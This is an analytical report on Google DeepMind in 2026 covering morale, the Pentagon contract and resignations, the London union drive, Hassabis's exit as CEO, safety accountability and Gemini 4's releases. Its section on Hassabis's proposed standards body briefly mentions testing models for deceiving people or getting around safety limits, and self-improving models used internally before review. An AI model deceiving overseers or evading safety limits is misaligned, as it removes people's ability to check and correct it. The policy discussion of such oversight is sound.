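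The comparison has limits. Pencavel warned that his observations were few and might look "almost anecdotal" to scholars used to thousands. The hours were not randomly assigned, so something else about the long weeks may have affected output. A study of call-centre staff by Collewet and Sauermann, which soon.works also summarises, found no threshold. When staff worked 1% more hours in a day, they handled about 0.9% more calls.

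Research output is also harder to count than shells or phone calls. A Gemini researcher may do the most valuable work of the month in one afternoon by choosing the right change to the training data, and a mistake made while tired could waste an expensive training run. So fatigue might reduce DeepMind's output more than it reduced a munitions plant's. It might also reduce it less, since an engineer's long day can include hours of waiting for an experiment to finish, while the munitions workers handled poisonous chemicals. The study is good evidence against expecting much from 60-hour weeks, but it can't show how much those weeks delayed a model.

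### A chief executive "known but not seen"

Employees compared Hassabis unfavourably with Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on AI. The engineer who worked 60-hour weeks called Brin "incredibly hands-on" and could not remember ever seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. The former employee told Nolan that Hassabis was not a very inspiring leader, "certainly not the way people talk about Dario" (Amodei, of Anthropic), and called him "more of a guy who is known but not seen".

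Google replied that Hassabis was present and covered both London and Mountain View time zones. Both sides could be right, since Nolan does not say which office the engineer works in, and someone in California would see less of a chief executive who lives in London. Alex Turner, who made a similar complaint to Axios, seems to have been in that position, because he once offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions about a proposal.

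Hassabis's response to that proposal is rare evidence of how he dealt with an unhappy employee. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, writes that he emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian in February about Google's contracts with US immigration agencies, and that none of them replied. On 1 April he sent Hassabis a direct message about military contracts. This time Hassabis answered, telling him to have two senior policy staff evaluate his ideas, but Turner heard no more from him about it.

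Hassabis may also have been absent because of how the work was divided. If Kavukcuoglu was already running model development, as several people told reporters, Hassabis had little reason to visit the Gemini area every day. An engineer who still thought of him as the boss would have taken his absence for neglect, even though the executives saw it as part of an agreed division of labour. Google could have reduced that misunderstanding by telling staff about the arrangement earlier.

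The comparison with Amodei is weaker evidence, because the former employee was repeating what people say about another company. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the union, Steinhorn (2026) also quotes a current DeepMind employee who criticized that kind of admiration, calling Anthropic "Dario-pilled".

### From the dropped pledge to the Pentagon deal

Anger over military work had been building at DeepMind for years before Gemini fell behind. According to Turner, Google bought the lab in 2014 on the promise that it would never use its AI for military purposes. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The same year, Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support lethal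 autonomous weapons, which attack people without a human deciding to.

Google continued to sell cloud services to governments and armed forces. Employees objected to contracts such as Project Nimbus, a roughly $1.2 billion agreement that Google and Amazon made with Israel in 2021. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to TIME, which saw a copy.

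On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. Nolan reports that the change angered many engineers, who felt Google was breaking a promise, and she traces the later union drive to it.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products within six months, as Fortune (2026) reported in early May. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

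Turner, who worked on AI safety, spent about two months trying to keep Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. He organised a petition to Dean that about 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed. Dean then joined a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal. It included contract language that would rule out targeting without human control, and it called for a review body under the chief scientist. Google would have to report any decision to overrule that body to all its AI employees in a yearly report.

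Over lunch, Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. The two policy staff Hassabis had chosen never sent Turner an assessment. Turner writes that senior managers had told him throughout March not to worry, because Google's leaders cared about these issues and would not sign such a deal.

Google signed the deal on Monday 27 April. Reports differ on whether its employees objected before or after that. Nolan writes that more than 580 of them, including senior DeepMind researchers, later signed an open letter urging Pichai to reconsider. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* says that more than 600 had demanded that he reject the deal hours before Google signed it. Turner, who signed the letter, also remembers it coming first, so that order is more likely. If so, Google went ahead knowing about the objections, which matters for morale.

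The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It also says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the companies that signed have no right to control or veto what the government does with their technology, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, which cites The Information. Turner points out that "should not" is not binding, and considers Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's.

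### Google's case for the deal

Google defended the deal mostly in general terms. A spokesperson told the BBC that the company has a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes checking them against its AI principles and acceptable-use rules, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google also says that the benefits of its work must outweigh the risks and that nobody should use AI without appropriate human oversight, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*.

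According to Turner, Hassabis told his staff that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would win out, and that its principles had not changed. Turner replied that a company can support a democracy and still limit what it sells. He also thought that "the benefits outweigh the harms" was not a principle, since a company can decide that case by case once it sees the contract.

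Two other points count in Google's favour. Most of its competitors, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would not have kept frontier AI out of the Pentagon, though it would have left Anthropic less isolated. Refusing could also have hurt Google, as it had just hurt Anthropic. Turner himself had warned colleagues that Google was likely to give in because it had many government contracts and was fighting monopoly cases.

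Google's review process sometimes stops a project. Turner acknowledges that the company quit the bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and counts this in its favour. A review before signing is less useful for a classified deal that covers any lawful purpose, because Google doesn't know in advance what the military will do with the models and may not find out later. Google's critics have the stronger argument on that point.

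### How many people cared

Nolan writes that the deal "slipped largely under the radar" for many employees but was existential for others. Turner says that Google never announced the deal internally and that he heard about it late at night in a private group chat.

The available numbers are consistent with a committed minority objecting. Six hundred signatures would represent about 0.3% of the company's more than 190,000 employees, though the share must have been higher at DeepMind. When Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that Google should stand with Anthropic, more than 125 people responded with a heart. Many others may have agreed but kept quiet. Axios' sources said the subject often came up in exit interviews, and one described a "constant battle" for people with moral objections that had led to "emotional burnout".

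Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, was one of the most outspoken critics. He called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said he was "incredibly ashamed". He resigned five months later, in early October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes her as telling the BBC that people were "scared of retaliation". Google says its policies prohibit retaliation. Outside DeepMind, René Mayrhofer, Google's director of Android platform security, resigned in June with a note titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", according to Business Today (2026).

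| Person | Work at Google | Resigned (2026) | In their own words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | AI safety research at DeepMind | June | "I couldn't stay at Google in good conscience" | Turner |
| René Mayrhofer | Security of the Android platform | June | Leaving had become "unavoidable" | Business Today |
| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist at DeepMind | October | Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" | Financial Express |
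| Sofia Liguori | AI for electricity grids at DeepMind | October | Military work "makes me feel ashamed to work at Google" | IBTimes UK |

Dean had signed the 2018 pledge too, and Turner praised him for leaving in August. But Turner added that no public information suggests Dean left because of the Pentagon deal.

Liguori's resignation started another argument, about what staff may say. Her contract barred her from criticising DeepMind for life. Some colleagues compared the clause to the novel *1984*, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, which draws on the Washington Post. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees, and it changed the contracts of new recruits. Current employees want the clause removed from their contracts too. Such a clause gives people who talk to reporters another reason to stay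 anonymous.

### The London union bid

On 5 May, eight days after Google signed the deal, two British unions asked it to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's London staff. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted for the request. That is weak evidence of opinion across the lab, because the percentage doesn't show how many members the CWU had there and, as Fortune (2026) noted, DeepMind's employees in general had not voted. Fortune reported that the unions would represent around 1,000 staff.

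The organisers wanted Google to promise not to develop technology meant mainly to harm people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let employees refuse projects on moral grounds. Computer Weekly reported that staff were also considering "research strikes" on Gemini.

Google declined to recognise the unions but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. That opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to impose recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application by the same two unions about Google UK, but Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026.

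The talks went slowly. A person familiar with them told Nolan that the two sides had clashed over which staff the union would represent. After Hassabis gave up the CEO post, some employees worried that American managers would be tougher negotiators.

The staff had still not voted by 1 December, when Steinhorn wrote that a ballot was coming soon and would cover about 1,200 people. The organisers hope that more than half of them will take part. Since 6 April 2026, however, a union has needed only a majority of the votes cast to win recognition, according to the British government's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. If only 400 people voted, 201 could win recognition for all 1,200. Under the old rules, the union would also have needed support from 40% of the whole group, or 480 people.

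Union recognition would not give the organisers what they want most, a say over contracts like the Pentagon deal that prompted their campaign. The unions formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC reported that business strategy falls outside that. Steinhorn writes that DeepMind makes the same legal argument and says staff cannot negotiate over which contracts they work on. A recognised union could therefore do more about 60-hour weeks than about the Pentagon deal.

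### Which came first, low morale or late models?

Axios' article partly blames poor morale for the delays but gives no example of low morale slowing work on a model. The one source it describes as having worked on model training blamed the neglect of agentic coding. People also told Axios that burnout came from feeling one step behind, so in their account the lab fell behind before morale dropped. Axios' interviews therefore support Fortune's version at least as well as the claim in Axios' headline.

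The order of events also supports Fortune's account. The engineers date the neglect of coding to the summer of 2025, before Gemini 3 came out. In July 2026, Axios described the drop in morale as recent, and a recent drop can't explain a choice managers made a year earlier.

The defence dispute is the least likely of the complaints to have delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. DeepMind staff protested against military contracts in 2024, and many were angry when Google dropped its pledge in early 2025, yet the lab moved to the front of the field with Gemini 3. Google's weakness in coding was already well known inside the company when it signed the Pentagon deal on 27 April 2026.

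None of the four people in the table is known to have worked on the late model. The day after Google announced the deal, Liguori began what she called a personal "sick-out", using sick leave and holiday to stop working for a time, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. But her job was to help electricity grids route power more efficiently. There was no wider stoppage either, and Liguori said in October that she and her colleagues "should have gone on strike this year".

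Low morale and late models could also share a cause, rather than one causing the other. If managers neglect coding one summer, the next flagship model is likely to be weak at it, and the engineers who have to fix it at short notice are likely to resent the managers. The engineer who criticised the 60-hour weeks described this sequence to Nolan, saying that Google "dropped the ball a little bit", that months passed before anyone noticed, and that people then had to catch up and "it also becomes political". The shortage of computing power may also have both frustrated researchers and limited how many versions of a model they could test.

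Poor priorities best explain the timing of events. They account for the weak model, the rush to fix it and much of the resentment, even if morale wasn't low in 2025. They don't account for the anger over military work, which had a separate history. If this explanation is right, Google was correct to tell Axios that low morale didn't cause the shortfall in its models, but poor priorities reflect at least as badly on its management.

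Once the model was late, the delay and low morale could have made each other worse. Being behind led to long weeks and made offers from other labs more attractive. Tired people may have worked less well, and those who left took their knowledge with them, which would have made it harder to catch up. Each step is plausible, and witnesses have described the early ones, but the last step, in which low morale slowed progress further, has the least evidence.

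Any delay from low morale was probably small. DeepMind kept releasing Flash models over the summer while morale was low, though Flash is easier to improve than Pro. It also continued training Gemini 4 and announced the flagship on 30 September, with the union dispute still unresolved.

Low morale most likely did damage in the coding team, because Jumper and Adler were both leaving it by the end of June. Neither has said that low morale was the reason. If it was, Google lost two of its most accomplished scientists on the problem that was delaying the model because of it.

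## Did Hassabis choose to step down, and did DeepMind lose independence?

Hassabis probably chose to step down as CEO, but Google had already moved much of the job to Koray Kavukcuoglu. DeepMind lost some independence with the change, but it had lost more in 2023, when it became responsible for the models behind Google's main products.

### Four explanations for the exit

Insiders and outside observers have offered four main explanations. If one of them were the main reason, some things should have happened and others should not have:

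| Explanation | Should have happened | Should not have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis wanted to return to science and AGI strategy | He lost interest in running products well before the change | He fought to keep the job |
| Google reorganised because DeepMind was underperforming | Planning began after Gemini fell behind in 2026 | Google promoted the man in charge of building Gemini |
| Hassabis and Google disagreed about research | He publicly favoured other methods than the company did | Google kept paying for the research he favoured |
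| People who put products and Cloud first took control | Authority moved to them step by step | The new head put research ahead of products |

### The wish to return to science

Albergotti's two sources said that nobody had pushed Hassabis out and that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive rather than a scientist. When Albergotti spoke to him in June, Hassabis seemed uninterested in discussing Google's AI products, even the successful ones. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Pushmeet Kohli recalls meeting Hassabis about ten years ago, expecting a CEO and coming away feeling that he had met a scientist.

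But if Hassabis has had this temperament for a decade, it can't explain why he left the post in August 2026. His estimate of how far away AGI was had changed, however, from three to five years early in the year to two to three by the autumn. He told Mint that helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely was probably the most important thing he could do in the next few years.

That belief could also have been a reason to stay, since the head of a lab that may build AGI has more direct control over it than an adviser. Leaving makes more sense if Kavukcuoglu was already making the decisions about Gemini, and if Hassabis thought the greatest danger came from the race between labs, which no single lab can stop. He had made the second argument publicly three weeks earlier, when he proposed a new body to test the most powerful models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led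 global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials on the plan. This work is better evidence of what he wanted than his memo, because he did it before he had to justify leaving.

Albergotti's sources knew how Hassabis felt about the job but may not have known what Pichai would have done if Hassabis had asked to keep it.

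### Late models, and who was responsible for them

One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan thought the trouble with Gemini might have hastened the change, because Google tends to reorganise whatever is failing. The dates don't support this as the main reason. Google made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect, reporting to Pichai, in June 2025, five months before Gemini 3 and a year before the next flagship missed its release date.

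The choice of successor also doesn't fit the idea that Google removed Hassabis because the flagship was late. Albergotti's sources said Hassabis had spent the past year handing the running of Gemini to Kavukcuoglu. If so, Kavukcuoglu was at least as responsible for the delay as Hassabis, yet Google promoted him. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, wrote that the news "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu had been running DeepMind day to day.

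A weaker version of this explanation could still be true. Because the flagship was late, Pichai may have wanted one person in charge of Gemini who answered only to him. The delay would then help explain why Google acted in August, even if the two men had already agreed on the change in principle. One Google executive told Albergotti that people at the company expected the change to speed up AI development, but Axios noted that Google did not attribute the change to delays.

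### World models against coding

Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, suggested on the day of the change that Hassabis and Google wanted different things. Shipper wrote on X that Google needed to catch up on coding, while Hassabis believed that other research, such as world models, mattered more for his long-term goal. World models are AI systems that learn to simulate the physical world and predict what will happen next.

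Shipper is an outsider, but Hassabis had said much the same himself. According to 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026), a Chinese account of his June interview at Cannes, he doubted that models that improve themselves through text and code alone could reach AGI. The article gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example of one. Hassabis thinks an intelligent system has to understand the physical world, which is why DeepMind puts so much work into its video models, Veo and Omni.

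Kavukcuoglu has since confirmed part of this. He told the Financial Times in November that he still worked very closely with Hassabis, but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had changed and no longer centred on research into frontier language models. Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo* carries the interview in Spanish.

Google didn't abandon the research Hassabis favours, though. In October, Pichai told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Google wanted to be at the frontier of every plausible approach to AGI. He credited work on world models for Gemini 4 Argon's strong results on tests of reasoning for robots (Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*). Nobody has reported that Hassabis opposed spending more on coding, or that Google turned down a project he wanted. The engineers who complained that coding was neglected blamed search and chat, and didn't mention world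 models. Hassabis and Google seem to have had different interests, which is a good reason to change jobs but isn't a dispute.

### Products, Cloud and a suspected falling-out

Authority did move step by step towards Kavukcuoglu, who had a mandate to improve products. When Pichai created the post of chief AI architect, he told company leaders that Kavukcuoglu would "accelerate how we bring our world-leading models into our products", according to Reuters.

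People who had worked with Hassabis disagreed about his commercial record even before his exit. Cai recalled a 2025 Reuters report in which some of them said he often put science ahead of making money for Google. Three people said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. Insiders also said he had worked against projects that might have brought in revenue or improved Google's position in the AI race. His allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business.

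Senior Cloud leaders welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment, but that doesn't mean they brought it about. He is also unlikely to put products ahead of research. He studied under Yann LeCun and built DeepMind's deep learning team. In November he called being at the frontier "priority zero", as quoted in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, and said that AGI was still the lab's guiding goal. His career is better evidence than the interview, since he would have been unlikely to tell a newspaper anything else.

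The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported a less friendly version. According to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, Hassabis demanded more control after Gemini's image generator embarrassed Google in 2024, and he got it. People close to DeepMind suspect a later falling-out at the top and think Kavukcuoglu outmanoeuvred him. The Next Web calls this informed speculation, and Google has not addressed it. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had handled Google's complicated internal politics well, but that could be said of almost anyone who rises to the top of a large company. Albergotti's account has better support for now, since nobody has described an actual quarrel.

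Most of these explanations can be true together. Hassabis may never have enjoyed the commercial side of the job. Google may have given that side to Kavukcuoglu from 2025 because it wanted models in products faster, and by 2026 the CEO job may have included little that Hassabis still wanted to do. The late flagship would then have given both him and Pichai a reason to stop waiting. Only Olson's version, in which Hassabis lost a fight, is hard to reconcile with a free choice. Even without a fight, the job would have been much easier to give up if Kavukcuoglu had already taken over most of it.

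### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* reports that Google let him keep the headquarters in London and pursue more or less whatever he liked. Turner says the deal also banned military use, but the ban did not last.

DeepMind's founders later sought more than a promise, asking for, among other things, the kind of legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Another option was to separate part of DeepMind from Google. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, according to Singh's summary of the same report in *What's going on at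 Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

After that, DeepMind gained influence inside Google and became less separate from it. The 2023 merger with Google Brain gave Hassabis a much larger lab, but Pichai wrote in his joint announcement with Hassabis that its research would "help power the next generation of our products and services". A year later, in *Building for our AI future*, Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams at Google Research into DeepMind, giving Google's product divisions a single source of models. This made Hassabis one of the most powerful people at Google. But Search, Cloud and the Gemini app now all depended on his lab, which gave Google a strong reason not to let it choose its own work.

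Pichai next appointed Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect in June 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, described this as a new senior vice president post reporting directly to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu also remained DeepMind's chief technology officer, and in that job he still reported to Hassabis. For nearly 14 months, Hassabis therefore shared authority over his deputy with Pichai, his own boss. The second engineer probably had this change in mind, among others, when telling Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

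In August 2026 Google removed the reporting line to Hassabis and kept the one to Pichai.

### London and Mountain View

The engineers who spoke to Nolan thought Google was partly absorbing the lab. DeepMind had lost its CEO and would not get another, and its new head worked in California. One engineer described a constant "background pressure" of work moving to Mountain View. Some staff wondered whether Google would eventually ease Hassabis out of the company.

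Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

The employees have a good point about the title. Kavukcuoglu was already a senior vice president, so he lost nothing personally, but Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that Google abolished DeepMind's separate CEO post. Google still has a CEO for Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, and could have given Kavukcuoglu the same title at DeepMind to show that the lab's standing was unchanged.

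Both sides can be right about location, since most of DeepMind's leaders may well stay in London while the person who makes decisions about Gemini works in Mountain View. Kavukcuoglu moved there in 2025 to be closer to the company's leaders, particularly Sergey Brin, and The Next Web reports that oversight of Gemini moved with him. So power over Gemini had shifted to California before the announcement. But there is some evidence against a general shift, as Google took computing power from Noam Shazeer's project in June 2026 and gave it to a team in London.

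Hassabis valued his distance from Silicon Valley, telling Mint that living away from it helps him think original thoughts. He also works a second shift from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m., when it is afternoon and evening in California, but Fortune (2026) reported in April that he used those hours for side projects. His successor wanted to be near Brin, who works with the researchers every day. A lab whose head works near the parent company's founders can get decisions faster but has less room to disagree with them.

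Google's promise of research autonomy is hard to check because the company hasn't explained what it means by the term. Hassabis had not always protected that autonomy. While he was CEO, DeepMind restricted publication and broke up the AlphaFold team, and he co-wrote the post announcing that Google had dropped its pledge on weapons. Researchers who hoped a chief executive in London would limit Google's influence had reasons to be disappointed well before August 2026.

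Kavukcuoglu also has two jobs with conflicting duties. While running DeepMind, he is still Google's chief AI architect, which lets him coordinate with the chip, Cloud and product teams and mediate when they and DeepMind compete for TPUs. His role as mediator may help DeepMind get more chips, and he told the Financial Times that the competition was not a zero-sum game. But he can't act only for DeepMind in these disputes, as a separate CEO could.

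Because the talks on a separate legal structure failed, DeepMind's independence depended on informal protections, above all Hassabis's reputation and his position as head of the lab. The first engineer was right to call the August change a small step, because the lab had little formal protection left to lose.

### Who answers for safety now

When Google formed the merged lab in 2023, Pichai wrote that Hassabis would lead the development of its "most capable and responsible" general AI systems. In their August 2026 messages, neither Pichai nor Hassabis wrote anything similar about Kavukcuoglu, used the word "safety", or said who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. According to Axios, Kavukcuoglu told staff in a separate message that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but he focused on the Gemini roadmap.

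Announcements about new jobs rarely set out safety procedures, so their silence doesn't mean that Google has none. Together with other sources, they still allow a partial picture of who is responsible for what:

| Work or decision | Who is responsible | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app | Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai | Pichai and Hassabis |
| Technical research on AGI safety | Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis | Observer |
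| Responsible AI work, testing and evaluation | Teams in DeepMind and in Google's central Trust and Safety group, as of April 2024 | Pichai |
| Strategy on AGI | Hassabis, working with Pichai | Pichai and Hassabis |
| Final approval to release a model | Nobody named in the August messages | Pichai and Hassabis |

Pichai split the responsibility teams between DeepMind and Trust and Safety in 2024, saying this would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". The August messages don't mention either group. Judging by the reporting lines, Kavukcuoglu is responsible for Gemini's safety and Pichai is responsible for Kavukcuoglu. Pichai spoke as if he shared responsibility for safety in October, when he told Kantrowitz that "we" had tested Argon for safety and had taken longer with it than with other models because of its capabilities.

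Pichai wrote that Hassabis would advise "across models and research", but neither man mentioned a power to delay or stop a release. Hassabis's title of chair doesn't make clear whether he has that power. A chair normally leads a board, but the messages mention no board, and Bonk (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* that DeepMind had no separate chair before. Turner had suggested a review body under the chief scientist, a title Hassabis now holds at Alphabet. Such a body would have given him a formal say over at least military uses, but neither he nor Pichai announced one.

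The person under the most pressure to release Gemini quickly therefore also answers for its safety. This was also true when Hassabis was CEO, but he had spent years talking publicly about the dangers of AI, and Axios reported that many people saw him as a good steward for Google's ambitions. Kavukcuoglu has said less in public, though he told the Financial Times that Google would never completely give up human oversight of AI systems that improve themselves, for fear of losing control of them.

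### The framework Hassabis published in July 2026

On 14 July, three weeks before he gave up the CEO post, Hassabis called on the United States to create a standards body for the most powerful AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

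Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described how the system would work:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, whether it is open or closed and wherever it comes from. Weaker models, such as those from most startups and universities, are exempt.
2. Frontier labs voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get around safety limits.
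3. Once the tests have proved reliable, they become compulsory. A frontier model then has to pass before anyone can release it in the US.
4. If the danger is serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

The labs would help write the first tests. Later, the body would develop its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. Hassabis wrote in the essay only that the board would include independent experts, but he told Axios that independent members should form a majority. He wanted the body to be running before the end of 2026.

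*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the time limit as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". Read literally, that is a maximum, so a lab could hand over its model a week before release and still comply.

The proposal was popular with people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes regulation of technology, said it had merit and was better than direct government control. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a stricter agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

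Critics doubted that a body paid for by the AI industry would be strict with it, and FINRA's record gives them some support. Kahn cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of the first year in which FINRA could publicly label high-risk brokerages as restricted. FINRA labelled none, but the consultants thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that sue over securities, so it has an interest in finding FINRA too lenient. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. Hassabis gives no date for that and doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary.

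Tying the tests to release also leaves some models untested. Kahn points out that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military without ever selling it in the US. A lab could also keep a model for internal use. Hassabis warns in the essay about AI systems that improve themselves, and Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement for Gemini's recent progress. Yet a lab could spend months using such a model to build its successor before it had to show either one to the standards body.

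Hassabis published the framework as a personal essay, and it doesn't commit Google to anything. As CEO, he was well placed to offer Gemini for outside testing without waiting for a new law. Now he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu and Pichai to do it. Pichai at least seems open to the idea, since he told Kantrowitz in October that common standards and independent evaluators were the natural next steps for the industry, and that regulation would play a part.

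## Did Google catch up afterwards, and was the new leadership the reason?

Google was back among the top three AI labs on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the leadership change, and it briefly had the top-ranked model in the autumn. The new leadership was probably not the main reason, because Google had chosen its key investments and begun training Gemini 4 before August. The better models did not reassure investors, who cut Alphabet's value by about half a trillion dollars in one day in October.

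### Four models in seven weeks

Gemini 4 Argon was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence. The same day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 index points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores aren't comparable with those from the spring because the index had since become much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 57 points in May to 30 by September.

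Argon improved most in agentic work, where Gemini had been weak. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 57%, compared with about 4% for 3.1 Pro. Only two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored higher. Argon also made things up much less often. When it couldn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 15% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 51% for Astra. But Argon answered only half of the questions correctly, five points fewer than 3.1 Pro, so some of its gain came from declining to answer more often.

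Four weeks later Google announced Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first on the firm's index with 59 points, nine more than Argon. The firm had launched a new version of the index the day before, the first to use mostly private data. Carbon's result is more convincing because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

Carbon was only one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, though, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*. It came first in four of the nine tests and trailed in coding and knowledge work. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reported that only selected users had access to it, starting with cyber defence companies.

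By mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place on the index with 65 points, according to Hindustan Times' *Google’s Gemini Hydrogen is a considerable leap for lighter, workhorse AI models*. By then Google had opened Carbon to its top-tier subscribers, but most customers could never use it while it ranked first.

The other two models were cheaper. Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) described Hydrogen as a fast model for everyday tasks and agents. Hydrogen scored slightly higher than Argon, which was only six weeks old. Neon followed six days later, and Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) presented it as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

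| Model | Announced (2026) | Who could use it at first | Index score | Position at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | Selected users; everyone from 13 October | 53 (50 on the version of late October) | Level with GPT-6 Astra | Artificial Analysis |
| Carbon | 28 October | Selected users | 59 | First | Artificial Analysis |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | Everyone | 51, or 54 at its highest setting | Above Argon, below Carbon | Hindustan Times |
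| Neon | 18 November | Everyone | 61 | Third | Artificial Analysis |

Neon is the best evidence that Google fixed the weakness that held back Gemini 3.5 Pro. In Artificial Analysis' separate test of coding agents, Neon scored 59, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58. Neon cost $6.86 per task, against $15.47 for Fable and $12.61 for Opus. Neon's score can't be compared with the October results, when Artificial Analysis gave Opus 62 and Carbon 59, because both scores had dropped four points by November.

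Google had therefore caught up with the leaders by late November but had not overtaken them. Neon was about four points behind Fable 5.2 overall, a much smaller gap than Google's in the summer.

### The forecast of "zero"

On 7 August, two days after the leadership change, Kan and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that Google's "odds of reaching SOTA [state of the art] again have dropped to zero" and that they didn't expect Gemini 4 to reverse the decline. Carbon took first place 82 days later.

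Carbon led by only one point, on one index, for less than three weeks, so SemiAnalysis could reasonably call the lead modest. But its forecast of zero ruled out even a modest lead, and odds of one in ten would have been much easier to defend.

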